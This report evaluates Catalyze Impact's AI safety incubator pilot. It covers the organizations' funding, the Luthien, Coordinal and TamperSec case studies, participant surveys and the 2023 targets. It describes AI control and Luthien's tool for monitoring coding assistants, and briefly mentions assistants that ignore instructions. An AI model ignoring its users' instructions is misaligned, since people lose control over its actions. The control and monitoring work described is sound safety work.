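| TamperSec | Jonathan Happel | Protect AI hardware from tampering | For-profit | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a side project |
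| Netholabs | Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen, Jamie Boyd | Build computer models of whole brains | For-profit | No figure |
| More Light | Jay Ready | Protect people who speak out from inside AI laboratories | Non-profit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Ronak Mehta | Automate AI safety research | Probably non-profit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Jai Dhyani | Make AI control usable in business | Non-profit | $500,000 |
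| Live Theory | Sahil | Develop new research methods | Non-profit for now | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Diogo Cruz | Study how AI agents behave over days or weeks | Probably non-profit | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Aintelope | Angie Normandale, Joel Pyykkö | Imitate safe behaviour found in nature | Non-profit | $475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Rupi Sureshkumar, Cecilia Callas | Run fellowships for AI laboratory staff | Non-profit | $264,000 for six months |

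The ten organizations that named a figure wanted about $5 million in total, taking the lower end of each range. The circle provided about $315,000, or about 6% of that, so most of the founders needed to find money elsewhere.

The organizations were also at different stages. TamperSec had built two versions of its hardware. Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice, was planning its third animal research facility. About four people were already giving Live Theory much of their time, while Anchor Research did not yet have a website. In its 2025 job advertisement, Catalyze Impact wrote that the pilot had "incubated 11 organizations", but some of them were existing projects that joined for a few months.

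### Luthien

Dhyani, a machine-learning engineer who had worked at Meta and Amazon, founded Luthien to put AI control into everyday use. AI control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if nobody can be sure it is trustworthy. Most work on control took place in simplified research settings. Dhyani wanted to start with ordinary problems, such as coding assistants that ignore instructions, and find out what went wrong in practice. He hoped AI companies would be more willing to use control on their most dangerous systems if it was already an established engineering practice.

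Catalyze Impact reported that Luthien secured nearly $190,000 through the Seed Funding Circle within two months of starting. *Luthien*, Dhyani's 2025 fundraising page on Manifund, listed about $187,000 in total. Of this, $150,000 was a one-time grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the rest came from individuals who mostly gave $5,000 to $20,000 each. If both figures describe the same money, the fund provided four-fifths of it. Catalyze may have introduced Luthien to the fund, but a fund that exists to support AI safety could have found Luthien another way.

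Kidd also gave Luthien a grant, according to a comment from Manifund's Austin Chen. Dhyani had attended Kidd's programme, MATS, so it is hard to say how much of Luthien's early support came from Catalyze and how much from contacts he already had. Dhyani gave Catalyze a lot of credit. He said he had started with no idea how to build a company or a non-profit, and that within three months of the end of Catalyze's programme he had enough money for more than a year.

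In early 2026 Luthien announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator that only takes for-profit companies. The founders also said grants arrived too slowly, and they were still waiting for the US tax authorities to approve the non-profit for tax-deductible donations. They gave their own shares seven votes each and created a board seat for a director who would protect the mission, but they put off filling it. Bos had promised in 2023 to help founders set up this type of protection against drift from the mission.

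By then Dhyani had a co-founder, Scott Wofford. *Luthien*, a listing by UW CoMotion, the University of Washington's innovation centre, also names him. Wofford is not among the founders Catalyze introduced after the pilot, so Dhyani probably found him elsewhere.

Around June 2026, Dhyani announced in *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use* that Luthien's main product was ready and that he was leaving it. The product is free software that lets people monitor and adjust what passes between a coding assistant and the AI model behind it. While he was building it, the companies that make the assistants and models added many similar safeguards. One of them also restricted how customers could connect outside software, so Luthien's users risked losing their accounts. Dhyani concluded that a tool like his had few good uses left and that further work was unlikely to teach the field much.

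He considered this one of the best reasons to fail, because control methods were now widely used. That is good for AI safety, but it also suggests that Luthien made little difference. He did not claim to have influenced the companies' decisions, and commercial demand for better-behaved assistants would be enough to explain them.

Wofford took over the software and the company, which remained active. Dhyani reported that the non-profit had spent about $164,000, 87% of it on salaries, benefits and contractors. He used the remaining $30,000 or so to start Separatrix, another non-profit project, described in *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*. He and his partner Crystal Stellwagen, a software engineer, study how to make AI systems more likely to cooperate with people, for instance by testing them without deceiving them. Dhyani's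 donation records on Manifund show about $205,000 for Separatrix by late 2026, more than Luthien raised in its first months. If Catalyze taught him how to start an organization, it deserves some credit for Separatrix, which a count of surviving pilot organizations would leave out.

### Coordinal Research

Mehta left a machine-learning job after attending MATS in 2024 and applied to Catalyze. For his application, he built a weighted factor model, the kind of scoring spreadsheet Bos had used to choose her own project, and the results led him towards automating AI safety research. In spring 2026, he published a frank account of what followed.

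He first paired with a different participant. They split up in late January 2025, as the London phase was ending, and he began working with Thibodeau.

The pair combined Lyra Research with Vectis AI, presumably Thibodeau's unnamed company. Coordinal Research said its team had formed during the Catalyze programme. They wanted to build a system that would let a researcher describe an experiment in a sentence or two. AI agents would then write the code, run the experiment and produce a report, with a record of each step for the researcher to check.

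Catalyze Impact reported that Coordinal raised $110,000 through members of the Seed Funding Circle. According to Mehta, a funder heard both founders pitch separately at Catalyze and turned them both down. In April 2025, someone Mehta knew from a shared office put him back in touch with this funder, and he won the funder over by email. With some help from others, the founders secured $125,000 as an investment. The two sums are probably mostly the same money. Catalyze had introduced the founders to the funder, but it took another contact and several more weeks of work to get a yes.

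More than half of the money went on computing and contractors, and the rest was not enough for two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. Applications to several grantmakers failed. The founders registered a for-profit company, partly because they were tired of waiting for grants, and joined another accelerator. There they found that investors mostly wanted security products, and that a company would have to give up much of its safety vision to get strong funding.

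Mehta and Thibodeau separated in October 2025. Mehta worked with another co-founder from November until late January 2026 and then carried on alone. In a month, he improved his system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 is the score of a reference solution. The computing cost about $30,000. But a friend who was shown the public version of his product couldn't work out how to use it. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a budget of $1 million, citing a lack of research experience. Mehta put the organization into hibernation and said newer AI models already matched or beat his RE-Bench results.

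He doubts projects like his own mainly because AI companies soon build most useful safety tools themselves, and faster than a small outside group can. Dhyani's reason is similar. Two of the three organizations that Catalyze Impact chose as its most promising examples ran into this problem within about 18 months. Joe had argued in 2023 that an organization's direction matters more than its efficiency. These cases support him, since both founders could build working software but much of it became redundant.

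Mehta also thought the usual advice to find a co-founder was partly a way for funders to protect themselves, and that he should have trusted his doubts sooner or worked alone from the start. He suspected that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps a founder trying without giving the project a real chance. Coordinal's $125,000 was well within the $50,000 to $300,000 that the circle considers a typical need.

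He wrote this soon after burning out, and another founder might have used the same money better. He admits that he built too much before showing it to anyone. He still wrote warmly about Catalyze. In 2025 he had said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without it, which is the clearest statement by any participant that an organization exists because of the programme. A year later he was pessimistic about starting any new organization under current funding conditions.

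### TamperSec

TamperSec makes a secure box that fits around AI hardware in existing servers. The box detects very small physical changes and deletes a secret key if someone interferes with it, so others can tell the hardware is no longer trustworthy. This could prevent the theft of AI models and help governments check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, because such checks may depend on unaltered chips.

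A reader of Catalyze's introductions called TamperSec's work the most important technical contribution anyone could currently make to AI governance. Soon after the pilot, the company was hiring for two engineering jobs and one in business development, according to a notice posted by jonathan h with a deadline of 16 March 2025. TamperSec hoped to have a product ready for sale that year, but it is unclear whether it did.

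Even if TamperSec succeeds, it will be hard to say how much Catalyze contributed. Happel was working on the company full-time before the pilot, so Catalyze did not cause him to start it, though it may have sped it up or improved its plans. He also named three other supporters: Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. If all four organizations counted TamperSec among their successes, as each reasonably could, adding up their results would count one company four times.

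### The other organizations

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $128,000 for Live Theory, compared with $74,000 for Catalyze itself. Two groups of evaluators supported Live Theory, including the Main Track, which had recommended nothing for Catalyze. However, $70,000 of the $128,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too, so Live Theory could count on $58,000.

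AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed direction. It had planned to begin with a three-day retreat and 25 fellows from leading AI laboratories. In the testimonial that Catalyze published later in 2025, Callas described an AI safety communications project. She and her co-founder had found seed funding for it within a few months. She did not say how much they raised or what happened to the fellowship.

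Wiser Human received $15,000 through the Seed Funding Circle, less than 4% of what it wanted. Gomez said the team left the programme with a plan and materials it later used in larger grant applications. It is unclear how those applications turned out. It is also unclear whether Netholabs, More Light, Anchor Research and Aintelope were still active in late 2026. Small groups often work for long periods without announcing much, so the uncertainty is not a sign that they closed.

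The organizations that bring Catalyze's total to about 15 are harder to identify. Timaeus and Carma, the two that Mowshowitz credited to it, may be among them. The evaluations organization that Catalyze advised in early 2024 might be another. Catalyze may also be counting Coordinal separately from the two projects that merged to form it, in which case fewer than four are missing.

### How participants rated the programme

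Participants estimated that the programme had sped up their work as founders by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66% said their time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise, and 85% said so after the time in London.

Catalyze published the figures without saying how many people answered. The group was small, so a few answers could change the percentages a lot. If 16 people responded, each would account for about six points. The increase from 66% to 85% may also partly reflect a change in who answered. Teams went on to London only if both the participants and Catalyze agreed, so people who had got less from the online phase were more likely to have left.

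The figure of 11 months is harder to interpret. Bos first reported it as an average for participants. According to the job advertisement in September 2025, the programme had "either enabled the founding of their organization or accelerated their progress" by that average. Someone who would never have founded an organization without the programme has no number of months to include in an average, and Catalyze does not explain how it handled such answers.

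Participants also had to guess what would have happened to them without the programme, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had not taken part. Catalyze could have followed applicants who narrowly failed to get in. It received more than 200 applications, so there were probably enough of these people to estimate roughly how many would have founded an organization anyway.

Saving time also matters more for some organizations than for others, which the average doesn't reflect. Luthien and Coordinal were trying to build tools before large companies did, so saving 11 months could have determined whether they were useful or redundant. Live Theory is developing a new way of doing research, so whether it starts this year or next probably matters less.

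### Results against the 2023 targets

In its 2023 proposal, Catalyze Impact set targets by which to judge the pilot. None can be confirmed as met or definitely marked as missed:

| Target | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight suitable researchers and eight suitable entrepreneurs take part | Unknown | Catalyze named 16 founders but published no attendance figures |
| At least 30% of organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | Unknown, probably missed | Four of the eleven would have to do so; there is no known example |
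| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences | Unknown, not yet due | The two years end in February 2027 |
| At least three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the programme after four months | Unknown | Up to 11 of the 16 named founders had a co-founder, but most pairs may have met elsewhere |
| Over 80% of participants would recommend the programme | Unknown | Catalyze reported other ratings |
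| Participants make 20 useful new contacts on average | Unknown | Catalyze reported no number |

Catalyze wrote these targets for a larger and much more expensive programme, so missing some of them would not be surprising. Catalyze surveyed its participants and could easily have used the survey to check the targets for recommendations and contacts. It may have asked about them and left out the answers, or decided that other questions were more useful.

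The co-founder target is the closest to being met. Catalyze introduced four teams with more than one founder, with nine founders between them. Adding Mehta and Thibodeau makes 11, or 69% of those named. This assumes that the four teams all met through Catalyze and stayed together until June 2025, but only Mehta and Thibodeau are known to have formed their team there. The calculation also leaves out participants who don't appear in Catalyze's introductions, such as people who dropped out after the online phase. The true share is therefore probably lower.

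Four months is also a short test. Mehta and Thibodeau would count as a success under this target because they were still together eight months after the pilot, but they separated before they had a product other people could use.

The funding target looks too ambitious in hindsight. TamperSec was the only organization to name a figure above $1 million, so few of the others were trying to raise that much in their first year. By March 2026, Catalyze stated on its website that most of its organizations had raised six- or seven-figure sums. This may well be true, but it is a much easier standard to meet, since $100,000 is enough. Luthien and Coordinal passed that mark, and Live Theory did if it received its full matching pledge. Catalyze had about 15 organizations, so "most" would mean at least eight, but it did not name them or give the amounts.

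The research target has a few months left, but it suits only some of the organizations. Aintelope planned two or three papers by the end of 2025, and Anchor Research's experiments could also lead to papers. TamperSec, More Light and AI Leadership Collective had other aims, and Luthien and Coordinal mainly produced software. Catalyze set the target when it expected to support only technical research organizations. Four conference papers would now show that a few of the organizations do good research, but little about the rest.
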